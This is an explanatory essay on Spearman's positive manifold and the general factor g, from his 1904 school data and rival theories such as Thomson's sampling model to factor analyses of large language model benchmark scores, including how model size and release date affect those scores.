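# Spearman's positive manifold and the search for a general factor in large language models

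## What Spearman found in 1904 and what a general factor is

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test in a set correlates positively with every other, the positive manifold. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported it in 1904 and explained it by one general factor, now written as g. Psychologists have argued about that explanation ever since. The argument has recently extended to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they also show a positive manifold when researchers treat them as test-takers, as Krakauer (2026) does in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

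A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, they have no straight-line relation, and below 0, high scores on one test tend to go with low scores on the other.

### Spearman's study

Laboratories at the time put much effort into simple sensory tasks, but it was unclear whether these had anything to do with intelligence in ordinary life. To find out, Spearman tested 123 people in five series of experiments, which he reported in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). In the first series, he tested the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire, one at a time in his house. He measured the smallest difference in pitch, in the darkness of a card and in weight that each child could judge correctly about eight times out of ten. He then compared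 these three thresholds with three rankings of the children's intelligence, one for cleverness in school and two for common sense outside it. All nine correlations were positive, averaging 0.38.

The better-known figures come from a preparatory school that mainly trained boys for Harrow. Here Spearman tested pitch in 33 boys and took their examination places in four subjects, adjusted for age, along with a ranking for music. Practice sharpens the ear, so he kept only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons. Their correlations were these:

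| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. Oddly, musical talent correlates more strongly with Classics than with pitch discrimination. Spearman was struck most by the order of the correlations. With the subjects arranged as above, they shrink almost without exception from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and he took this "hierarchy" as a sign of a single source.

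He also corrected for measurement error, which pulls correlations towards zero. He divided the average correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For the village children this gave 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), or roughly 1. Spearman inferred that whatever the sensory tests had in common was also what the ratings of intelligence had in common. He concluded that all intellectual activity shares "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". The qualification in brackets became important in later work. He expressly put off the question of what the function was.

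Spearman's own data already contained an exception. When he compared two Latin exercises with two French ones, the same calculation gave 0.86, so the exercises in each language had something in common that they did not share with those in the other. Psychologists now call this a group factor, meaning a factor that only some of the tests share.

The study is weak evidence because it relied on 22 boys from one school, and its corrections sometimes affected the results more than the data did. In a second, younger group of village children, the raw correlation between pitch discrimination and the schoolmaster's rating was −0.25, and correcting for error and age changed it to +0.41. Spearman thought this series was too small to show much, except that a third variable can reverse a correlation. But the case for the positive manifold does not depend on his sample. De la Fuente, Davies and colleagues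 (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, count hundreds of later studies that found a general factor in large and varied batteries (sets of tests that the same people take).

### The one-factor model

In modern notation Spearman's hypothesis is one equation per test:

score j = loading j × g + specific part j

Here g is a person's standing on the general factor, an unobserved variable on which every test score in the battery depends positively. The loading measures how strongly the score on test j depends on g. The specific part is everything unique to that test, including luck on the day. An assumption of the model is that specific parts do not correlate with g or with one another.

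If every score, and g itself, is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean), the correlation between two tests is the average product of their scores. Multiplying the two tests' equations together gives four terms. Three contain a specific part and average to zero. The fourth is loading 1 × loading 2 × g², and g² averages 1, so the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. By the same reasoning, a test's loading is its correlation with g, and the squared loading is the share of its variance that g accounts for.

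Take four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first two correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the last two at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Tests 1 and 3 correlate at 0.63, and tests 2 and 4 at 0.48. Now multiply the correlations in pairs that use each test once:

r12 × r34 = 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024

r13 × r24 = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024

The products agree because each contains all four loadings exactly once. This equality is Spearman's tetrad condition, and it makes the hypothesis refutable. With three tests there is little to check, because one can usually find three loadings that reproduce the three correlations exactly. With four tests, most sets of positive correlations would fail the condition. For Spearman's four school subjects, the three products are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which are fairly close and agree as well as one could expect with 22 boys.

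Dynomight (2021), in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, gives the example of Bob, whose g is low but who does well on paragraph comprehension. If the model fit perfectly and we already knew Bob's g, his good result would not help us predict his coding speed, because g accounts for everything the tests share. Real batteries only approximate this. Similar tests, such as two arithmetic tests, correlate more than their loadings on g predict, so psychologists now mostly use a hierarchy with g at the top, broad group factors such as reasoning or memory below it, and the parts specific to each test at the bottom.

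### Factors and components

Factor analysis is a family of methods that explain the correlations between tests by a few unobserved variables, plus variation specific to each test. Many studies use principal component analysis instead. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures the most total variance. It summarizes the scores without any hypothesis about what produced them, so every data set has one. It also draws on all the variance in the tests, including the test-specific variance that a factor model separates out.

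How large the component comes out is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose k tests all correlate with one another at r. Weight them equally, with weights whose squares add to 1, so that each weight is 1/√k. The variance of the weighted sum is then 1 + (k − 1)r. The total variance of k standardised tests is k, and the first component's share is therefore

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with each other at only 0.3, the first component accounts for 37% of the variance. At 0.5, it accounts for 55%. Using fewer tests raises the share, and even five wholly unrelated tests would give 20%. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a lower bound on the share, which is 68% for Spearman's six measures. If every correlation is positive, a standard theorem about matrices (Perron–Frobenius) guarantees that every test has a positive weight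 on the first component. A large first component with all positive weights therefore restates the positive manifold and is not separate evidence for g.

The same formula can be rewritten as r + (1 − r)/k. If all the loadings are equal, the first term is the general factor's share of the variance, and the second is specific variance that the component also includes. Data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, show the difference. De la Fuente and colleagues analysed seven short cognitive tests from the study, with between about 11,000 and 332,000 people per test. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.49 and averaged 0.23, which gives a component share of 34% under the formula. The actual first component accounted for 35.8% of the variance, while the general factor in a one-factor model accounted for 26.5%.

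Published figures for people vary partly for this reason and partly because batteries and samples differ. De la Fuente and colleagues put the general factor at about 25% to 50% of test variance across studies. Krakauer cites 40% to 60%, but that range is for the first component. A fair figure for a broad battery of good tests is 40% to 50%, and seven brief tests will often give a lower one.

### What could produce the pattern

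Neither method identifies a cause. Dynomight illustrates this with a study of more than 600 Michigan college students, in which scores on fitness tests such as grip strength, pull-ups and running mostly correlated positively and never negatively. One number describes the students' fitness reasonably well, but hardly anybody concludes that a single organ produces it.

Spearman came to think of g as something like mental energy, a single quantity that differs between people and contributes to every kind of mental work. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the first serious rival explanation in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916). He used dice so that his argument would not depend on psychological assumptions. Each die stood for one small influence, and a "test score" was the total of that test's dice. The correlation between two tests is the number of dice they share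 divided by the square root of the product of their dice counts, so tests of 20 and 21 dice with 5 in common correlate at 0.244.

Thomson made up ten tests from 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted in only one test and none counted in more than five, so the tests had no general factor. He and his students threw the whole set 36 times to imitate a class of 36 boys. The results gave 1.04 on Spearman's own criterion, where a value near 1 was the sign of a general factor. Thomson also compared the theoretical correlations with those from a matching layout in which 19 dice counted in every test. The two tables differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that telling them apart would take more than a thousand subjects.

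Spearman protested, with remarks about prearranged cards and coins. Thomson granted that his layout was not random, but replied that it had still met the criterion. He held that the mathematics did not settle whether general ability is real or a fiction.

His later sampling theory does without the careful arrangement. Suppose the mind contains a large number N of small, independent abilities, which Thomson called bonds, and that each test draws on them at random. One test uses a fraction p of them and another a fraction q. The first then uses pN bonds, the second qN, and on average they share pqN. By the dice rule their correlation is about

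pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

The correlation is approximate because the actual overlap varies a little by chance, though less as N grows. For four tests with fractions p1 to p4, both tetrad products equal √(p1 × p2 × p3 × p4), so the tetrad condition holds. Fractions of 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36 reproduce every correlation in the example with loadings 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Yet the tests need not all have any element in common. If ten tests each draw on half the bonds, every pair correlates at about 0.5 and the first component accounts for about 55% of the variance, although only about one bond in a thousand enters all ten tests.

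Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's bonds are g under another name. In Tredoux's view, the correlations come from the assumption that any bond can help with any test, not from chance, and such bonds are just "a conjectured reservoir of general intelligence" in pieces. The argument has some merit, because g does exist in Thomson's model as the sum of a person's bonds. A test that uses a fraction p of the bonds correlates with that sum at √p, which is its loading. But raising Spearman's g should raise every score in proportion to its loading, while strengthening one of Thomson's independent bonds improves only the tests that use it. Tredoux's stronger objection is that Thomson never explained how a mind would select the right bonds for a task and combine their work.

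Two more recent theories do not rely on a random draw. In mutualism, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent and help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. In the simplest case there are two abilities, and each settles at its own starting capacity plus a fraction m of the other's level. If the starting capacities are independent and equally variable, the abilities have a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²), which is 0.55 when m is 0.3, even though they have no common cause. Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's theory. Each test requires several processes, some specific to its subject matter and some, such as control of attention, that a great many tests require. These shared processes can limit performance on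 all of those tests, and g is the statistical result of that overlap.

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical regularity, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause it. Sampling, mutualism and process overlap theories all accept a limited form of psychometric g but deny psychological g. Correlations cannot settle whether such a capacity exists. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, found a modern version of the bonds model and the g model "statistically indistinguishable", although the two imply very different accounts of the brain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi agrees about correlations, but in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) he suggests, without much confidence, that the geometry of the scores might help tell the models apart. A model with fewer factors than tests confines people's expected scores to a flat subspace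 of the space of all possible scores, whereas a model with more bonds than tests may not.

Defenders of g reply that their case never rested on correlations alone, and they cite genetics among other evidence. If a genetic variant acts through g, its effects on different tests should be proportional to the tests' loadings. De la Fuente and colleagues checked this in the Biobank data. They found 30 regions of the genome associated with a general genetic factor, and only three of those departed clearly from the expected proportions. Another 21 regions had uneven effects that did not fit the general factor. The 27 that did fit are hard to explain under any version of Thomson's theory in which each gene builds one bond. They are easier to explain if a gene can build many bonds, or if a gain in one ability spreads to the rest, as mutualism proposes. So many separate regions also give little support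 to the idea of a single biological source.

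## What factor analyses of language models have found

Researchers who apply these methods to language models replace schoolboys with models and examinations with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and public leaderboards list the scores of many models on the same benchmarks. Researchers then measure how scores on different benchmarks correlate across models.

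### Three factors in the GPT-3 generation

The first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, June 2023), analyzed the scores of 29 models on HELM, a collection of benchmarks from Stanford University. The models belonged to the GPT-3 generation, which has long been surpassed, and had between 0.41 billion and 530 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team used 27 of HELM's 34 tasks, excluding those with too many missing scores or no clear cognitive content.

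The correlations between tests averaged 0.56, with a median of 0.60. The positive manifold was not quite complete, because BLiMP, a grammar test, correlated at −0.05 with TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions.

Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors, a number they chose with the Hull method, which identifies the point where another factor stops improving the fit by much. The first, comprehension, accounted for 33% of the variance and loaded on tasks such as summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage. The second, language modelling (31%), loaded on tasks that score how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. The third, reasoning (17%), loaded on school mathematics and pattern puzzles. Together they accounted for 82% of the variance (the separate figures are rounded), and the researchers concluded that the capabilities of language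 models "are not monolithic".

The three-factor model fit the data badly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives 0.90 as the usual minimum. The index is 1 when a model reproduces the correlations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than assuming that the tests are unrelated. The team had expected a poor fit with so few language models, and checked the result with a Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks in nearly the same way, but it used the same 29 language models, so it could not correct for anything unusual about them.

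Two successive versions of OpenAI's text-davinci scored far above the other models on the reasoning factor. They scored 3.58 and 3.11, while the next best model scored 1.04 and most of the rest scored a little below zero. Summing the squares of the published scores shows that these two models account for about 78% of the variance in reasoning. Any two tests on which the same two models are far ahead will correlate strongly, whatever the tests measure. This probably explains why BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated at 0.97 with grade-school mathematics.

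The same caution applies to the study's most quoted result, on instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. Tuning correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). Such a trade-off would be evidence against a single ability, because one change raised some scores and lowered others. But more than half of the variance in language modelling comes from one small tuned model, InstructGPT-ada, which scored −4.00. The largest tuned OpenAI models and Anthropic's scored above average. The harm may be confined to small models, and Burnell and colleagues suggest that the smallest were too small to tune without damage.

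### One factor on the Hugging Face leaderboard

A much larger study followed in October 2023, the first version of Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). David Ilić, an independent researcher in Belgrade, wrote that version alone. Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 88 from the leaderboard of GLUE, an older set of language tests. The average correlation was 0.84, and one factor accounted for 85% of the variance. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than random data would produce, suggested two factors, but Ilić kept one.

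Two choices make the 85% hard to interpret. First, Ilić did not select among the models, and anyone could submit to the leaderboard, so it held many slight variants of the same few systems. A hundred near-copies count a hundred times in every correlation but add little more information than one model. Second, Ilić kept only subtests on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, just above the 25% expected from guessing on a four-choice question. This rule is reasonable, since a test on which everyone guesses measures only luck, but it raised the average correlation by excluding tests whose correlations would have been near zero.

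For the version published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024, Ilić and Gignac collected new data. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, which hosts the leaderboard. A clustering algorithm removed near-copies, leaving 2,680. They then dropped 264 models that had disappeared from the site three months later and one duplicate whose name differed only in capitalisation, leaving 2,415. They treated models as too similar to count separately if they had the same number of parameters and names within 20 single-character edits of each other, which left 591. Larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 gave much the same results, so near-copies do not seem to have created the factor. However, a filter based on names misses models that share a base model but have different names.

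Nine of the battery's twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering dozens of subjects. All 66 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73. Three composites of knowledge questions, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous facts, correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 and were effectively one test. Surprisingly, the lowest correlation was between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics section, on which models averaged 33% and 31%, not far above guessing. How strongly two tests correlate evidently depends on their difficulty as well as their subject.

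Ilić and Gignac had planned to fit a hierarchical model like the one psychologists use for people, with a general factor above four group factors: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The model failed because it produced negative variance estimates for two group factors, and a variance cannot be negative. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well either. A two-factor model fit only slightly better, and its factors correlated at 0.78.

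The researchers then fitted a bifactor model, in which a general factor affects every test and a narrower factor, independent of it, affects only some. The narrower factor covered the six tests of knowledge and reading. They also let the specific parts of some tests correlate, which Spearman's model does not allow. They did this for the two history tests, two tests of everyday sentence completion, and two mathematics tests, adding the mathematics pair after the software indicated that it would improve the fit. The comparative fit index rose to 0.984. This is weaker evidence for the model than if they had specified it in advance, because they adjusted it to the same data. A proper test would need data from a new set of language models.

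The general factor depends less on these adjustments because the high correlations are present whichever factor model is used. In the final version, its loadings averaged 0.81 and it accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The highest loading, 0.96, was for a composite of statistics, abstract algebra and econometrics. Across 577 language models, scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, rising steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. The correlation for the knowledge and reading factor was only 0.11.

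Ilić and Gignac named their factor artificial general ability, or AGA. The word "ability" avoids two disputes. Gignac had argued elsewhere that "artificial general intelligence" should mean a positive manifold among AI systems, whatever their level of performance, but most computer scientists use the phrase for human-level ability. Gignac also questioned whether models display intelligence or learned achievement. The two had a further reason for caution, since their battery contained no spatial tests and they expected a truly general factor to cover those too.

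### Why the factor was stronger than in people

Human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, well below the 0.73 for language models. Ilić and Gignac offer several reasons for the gap, most of them about measurement. People get tired or distracted and cannot answer thousands of questions, while the typical test in the models' battery had about 300 items and a reliability of 0.97, where 1 means no random error. The manual of the Wechsler scales, a standard intelligence test for adults, reports an average reliability of 0.88 for its subtests, and Ilić and Gignac think 0.75 to 0.80 is closer to the figure in practice. They add that every model processes text in the same way, whereas a person's state varies from day to day. The models' battery was also entirely verbal, and similar tests correlate more strongly.

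They checked two of these explanations and found neither sufficient. Their six shortest tests, with about 50 items or fewer, still correlated at 0.63. The verbal subtests of the Wechsler scales correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, higher than for human batteries in general but still below 0.73.

Together, though, the two explain most of the gap between 66% for language models and 40% to 50% for people. When two tests are equally reliable, Spearman's correction for measurement error divides their correlation by that reliability. For the verbal Wechsler subtests, this gives 0.63 to 0.68 with the manual's reliability estimate and about 0.71 to 0.77 with the paper's lower estimate. The same correction raises the language models' correlation from 0.73 to 0.75. Verbal subtests are usually among the more reliable ones, so the lower range is the safer guess, but even then the remaining difference is small.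 The percentages therefore don't show that ability is more unified in language models than in people.

### One factor, three or eight

The 2023 and 2024 studies seem to contradict each other, since the first rejected the idea of a single ability and the second reported a general factor. Part of the difference comes from the tests. HELM included direct measures of next-word prediction, which formed their own factor, and the Hugging Face leaderboard had no similar tests. The samples also differed. Burnell's 29 models came mainly from large developers and included both tuned and untuned versions, while the hundreds of models from the leaderboard were mostly smaller and open.

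The remaining differences between the studies come from what each team counted. Burnell's average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks implies that the first principal component explains at least 58% of the variance. Anyone who had stopped at that component would have reported a strong general dimension, though the same data yielded three factors.

The three factors were correlated. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling, and the last two correlated at 0.22. If the factors are treated as tests, a higher general factor reproduces these correlations when its loadings are almost exactly 1.0 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. On this reading, the general factor in Burnell's data is essentially the same as comprehension, and it explains about half of the variance in the three factors. This does not prove that a general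 factor exists, because three correlations can always be fitted in a similar way and each one is very imprecise with only 29 models, but it does mean that finding three correlated factors is not evidence against a general factor.

Later studies also disagreed. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) supports a single general factor across leaderboard benchmarks, again after allowing correlations between the parts of some test scores that the factor does not explain. One of these correlations, between TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was negative. The study dismisses multi-factor models because their factors would correlate so highly that the software could hardly separate them. By contrast, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 language models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, including long-document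 comprehension, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

The number of factors, eight, depends partly on the rules used to choose it. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component that captures more variance than a single test has, and added factors until they covered 85% of the total variance. Kaiser's rule is lenient when there are many tests and few test-takers. With 44 tests and 60 models, random scores would produce a largest component with the variance of about three tests, so under parallel analysis the first component would have to exceed that to be kept. The team also required the factors to be uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them. Anything the tasks have in common must then appear as tasks loading on several factors at once. MMLU, for example, loads at 0.64 on a factor for fine-grained inference and at 0.33 on one for social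 judgement.

The eight factors are not arbitrary, though the team does not claim that eight is the one correct number. When the team removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. When it used only six or seven factors, some of the skills merged or disappeared.

The number of components researchers use can depend on their purpose. Kearns describes a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues of 77 models on seven benchmarks, in which the first component captured about 80% of the variance and the first three captured 96.7%. Ruan's team used three because that worked best for predicting scores on new tasks.

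### Newer models and broader batteries

The early studies tested weak models on narrow batteries, so the general factor might have weakened as models took on more varied work, but so far it has not. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, using scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The benchmarks cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and operating a computer terminal. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. This is a factor share rather than a component share, so it is directly comparable with Ilić and Gignac's 65.6%.

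The loadings ran from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. If one factor is enough to explain the correlations between benchmarks, these loadings imply that even the least related pair should correlate at about 0.63. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, should correlate at about 0.76.

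Krakauer's result for a similar pair was quite different: MMLU-Pro and the older programming test HumanEval had a correlation of only 0.04. All 15 correlations among the six benchmarks were still positive. Many strong models had nearly reached the top of HumanEval by the time MMLU-Pro appeared, and a test on which most test-takers get almost full marks cannot correlate highly with anything. Krakauer also ran a principal component analysis on the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, not including MMLU-Pro, and the first component captured 90% of the variance. Krakauer compares this with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, but their figure is a factor's share of the variance rather than a component's, and it comes from a longer battery. With twelve tests and a mean correlation of 0.73, Ilić and Gignac's first component would have captured at least 75%. Other recent batteries also have high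 component shares, such as the 79.4% for economic benchmarks in *One Capability or Many?* (2026).

Haznitrama and colleagues also found a possible exception to the manifold. They adapted three tests from psychology and gave them to ten models. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on eleven standard benchmarks. But one of the tests, the picture version of Raven's matrices, correlated with the benchmark average at only 0.09. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of abstract figures, and psychologists regard it as one of the better measures of reasoning in people. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this result doesn't yet refute the manifold, but it is a reason to include more visual tests in the next large battery.

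Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, took the simpler approach of looking directly at the correlations between 15 benchmarks. It used rank correlations, which consider only the order of the models, because scores flatten out as models approach a benchmark's maximum. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If a single factor explained all the correlations, category would make no systematic difference after adjusting for the quality of each benchmark. The gap of 0.11 suggests that there are also group factors, though they are modest compared with what all the categories share.

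Individual correlations in this comparison can be very unreliable, since Epoch AI accepted any pair of benchmarks that shared at least five models. With only five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about one time in nine (14 of the 120 possible orderings). The median over all pairs is more reliable. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a principal component analysis of the raw scores also gave a first component with only positive weights, but it explained half of the variance, less than in any of the smaller batteries.

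Benchmarks that cover a long period also tend to correlate highly, as Epoch AI points out, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. One of the 15 benchmarks, METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

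## How much of the factor is model size, release date and shared training

Release date alone can produce a general factor. Suppose two benchmark scores are related only because both rise over time. Each score is the sum of a common time trend, with a variance of 3 across the models in the sample, and a separate skill, with a variance of 1. The trend and the two skills are independent, so each score has a variance of 4, of which 3 is shared, and the scores correlate at 3/4 = 0.75. Among models released on the same day, the trend is constant, so the correlation is 0.

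Ten benchmarks of this kind would all correlate with one another at 0.75. They would satisfy Spearman's tetrad condition exactly, and the first principal component would capture nearly 78% of the variance. Yet a model that beat its contemporaries on one benchmark would be no more likely to beat them on another. Model size can have the same effect as release date.

Age poses a similar problem when psychologists test children, so Spearman adjusted his pupils' examination ranks for it. Among adults, no single known quantity affects test scores as strongly as size affects a language model's. The models on Hugging Face's leaderboard range from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Cartography* that many entries are fine-tunes (models trained further), merges or compressed copies of a few base models. Developers also build each model to beat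 its predecessors, often on the same benchmarks that are in the battery, and train their models on overlapping collections of internet text.

Selective release may weaken the factor. Kearns points out that companies may release only models that do well in internal tests. If release requires a high total score, a model that is weak in one subject has to be strong in another, which lowers the correlations between subjects.

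### Model size

Kearns measured the effect of model size using the scores of 4,395 models from the leaderboard on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems on which earlier models had done worse than the average person. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. Rank correlations between pairs of subtasks averaged 0.64 and ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve that predicted a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. The curves accounted for between 12% and 52% of the variance in scores. When Kearns correlated the variation that the curves left unexplained, the average fell to 0.48 and a few pairs became slightly negative.

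That drop makes the contribution of size look smaller than it is, because removing size also removes part of each score's variance. If size accounts for a fraction s of the variance in every score, controlling for it changes a correlation of r to

(r − s) / (1 − s)

A drop from 0.64 to 0.48 implies an s of about 0.31, which is well within the range of Kearns's curves. Size would then account for 0.31 of the original 0.64, or nearly half. This estimate is rough because it treats all the subtasks alike and applies a formula for ordinary correlations to rank correlations.

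Kearns draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is "illusory" and stands in for model size. Kearns compares statistical models with five factors each. In the plain version, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks shared, and the next accounted for 16%. Kearns's preferred version transforms the scores to straighten the S-shaped curves, allowing for guessing, and makes every factor depend on parameter count. Its two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

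But Kearns also fitted a version with the transformed scores and no size term, and its two largest factors held 41% and 37%. The dominant factor had therefore split even without the size term. The split does not rule out a general factor, because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate. In the preferred version, parameter count still accounted for 38% of the variance in one of the two largest factors and 55% in the other. If parameter count affected both factors along the same curve, that alone would make them correlate at √(0.38 × 0.55), or about 0.46.

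Other results in the thesis suggest that the dominant factor is more than a stand-in for size. Parameter count accounted for only 47% of its variance. Kearns also predicted scores on each subtask from either parameter count or the other 18 subtasks, fitting the predictions on the lowest-scoring 80% of models and testing them on the rest. The average squared error was 3.56 with parameter count alone, 1.47 with five principal components of the other subtasks, and 1.16 with the preferred model's factors, though the last two did not differ significantly. Scores on other tasks evidently contain a good deal of information that parameter count does not. Some of it may still concern scale in a broader sense, since parameter count does not measure how much text a model was trained on.

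Size doesn't improve all skills equally. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), the logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variance in factual knowledge recalled from training, but about 50% of the variance in linguistic competence. The slope for knowledge was also twice as steep. These differences are compatible with a single factor, because skills can have different loadings on it. Size alone would make the two skills here correlate at √(0.81 × 0.50), or about 0.64.

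### Factor structure and noise in 4,287 models

Hardy and colleagues analyzed nearly 88 million answers to individual questions from 4,287 models on all six of the leaderboard's benchmarks. They compared six factor structures on hundreds of random samples of questions. A structure with six unrelated benchmark factors had a comparative fit index of 0.34. A single general factor raised the index to 0.76, and a bifactor model, with a general factor and an independent factor for each benchmark, raised it to 0.84. Letting the benchmark factors correlate raised it further, to 0.89, but made the model much worse at predicting held-out answers, so they preferred the simpler bifactor model.

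Even that model's index is below the usual minimum of 0.90. When the team shuffled the questions into random "benchmarks", the index fell by only about 0.05, so grouping questions by their actual benchmark adds little once the model includes a general factor. The team also warns that bifactor models tend to overestimate the strength of the general factor in human data, and that nobody has studied whether they do the same with language models.

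The researchers then estimated how each factor changed with size, controlling for the type of tuning and who had submitted the model. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 on the general factor's scale. The factor specific to MMLU-Pro, the most knowledge-heavy benchmark, rose by 0.52. Changes in the other five factors ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. So size mostly affects what the benchmarks have in common, with an additional effect on knowledge.

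Models that used a chat template, the fixed layout that marks out turns in a conversation, scored 1.82 higher on the factor specific to instruction following. They scored 1.03 lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning from loosely connected pieces of information, and only 0.22 lower on the general factor. Developers can evidently use tuning to change narrow skills in opposite directions with little effect on the general factor.

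Raw benchmark scores scale less consistently with model size. About 40% of their variation was linked to size, but the average effect of size accounted for less than 14 of those 40 percentage points. The rest came from differences between benchmarks, architectures and contributors in how steeply scores rose with size.

Noise also limits what we can infer from a model's position on the general factor. Hardy and colleagues ranked the models by that factor after applying their controls, and this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 43 models in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The factor separates strong models from weak ones fairly well but is a poor guide to which of the strongest is best. In small samples of questions, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, while four of the six narrower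 benchmark factors were below 0.3.

### Release date

Krakauer removed the linear time trend from 19 models' scores on each of five benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval, school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). The trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. Removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were still positive, with an average of 0.71.

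As with size, the drop understates how much the control removed. For five benchmarks, a first component of 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.875. To reduce that to 0.71, the trend must account for about 57% of the variance in each score, which agrees with Krakauer's fitted lines. About two-thirds of the original correlation came from the trend. The remaining correlation is still substantial, and models that scored high for their release date on one benchmark usually did so on the others.

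Some of the remainder may still be due to release date. Krakauer observes that progress sped up around the middle of 2024, which a linear trend cannot capture. If all five benchmarks sped up together, the scores left after removing that trend would still correlate. Adjusting for date also leaves differences in resources. Meta released Llama 2 70B Chat four months after GPT-4, yet on Krakauer's 0-to-100 scale for the general component it scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 models in the full data set, too few to remove the effect of size as well.

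*One Capability or Many?* found a similar effect with different benchmarks. Release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor, and adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. When the study counted each base model once instead of counting every configuration separately, the drop grew from 14.9 to 24.1 points, because repeated entries had made the date's contribution look smaller.

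Adjusting for both date and training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) lowered the share by only 9.3 points, less than adjusting for one control did. This is possible because a share can stay high if the controls shrink the other factors along with the first. Kearns's 72% and 41% are also shares of this kind, so we cannot tell from them how much common variance there was to begin with.

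### Has the factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that the general factor rose and then fell. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the last period. In Krakauer's view, developers had all been taking the same approach, training larger networks on more data, and then began to specialise.

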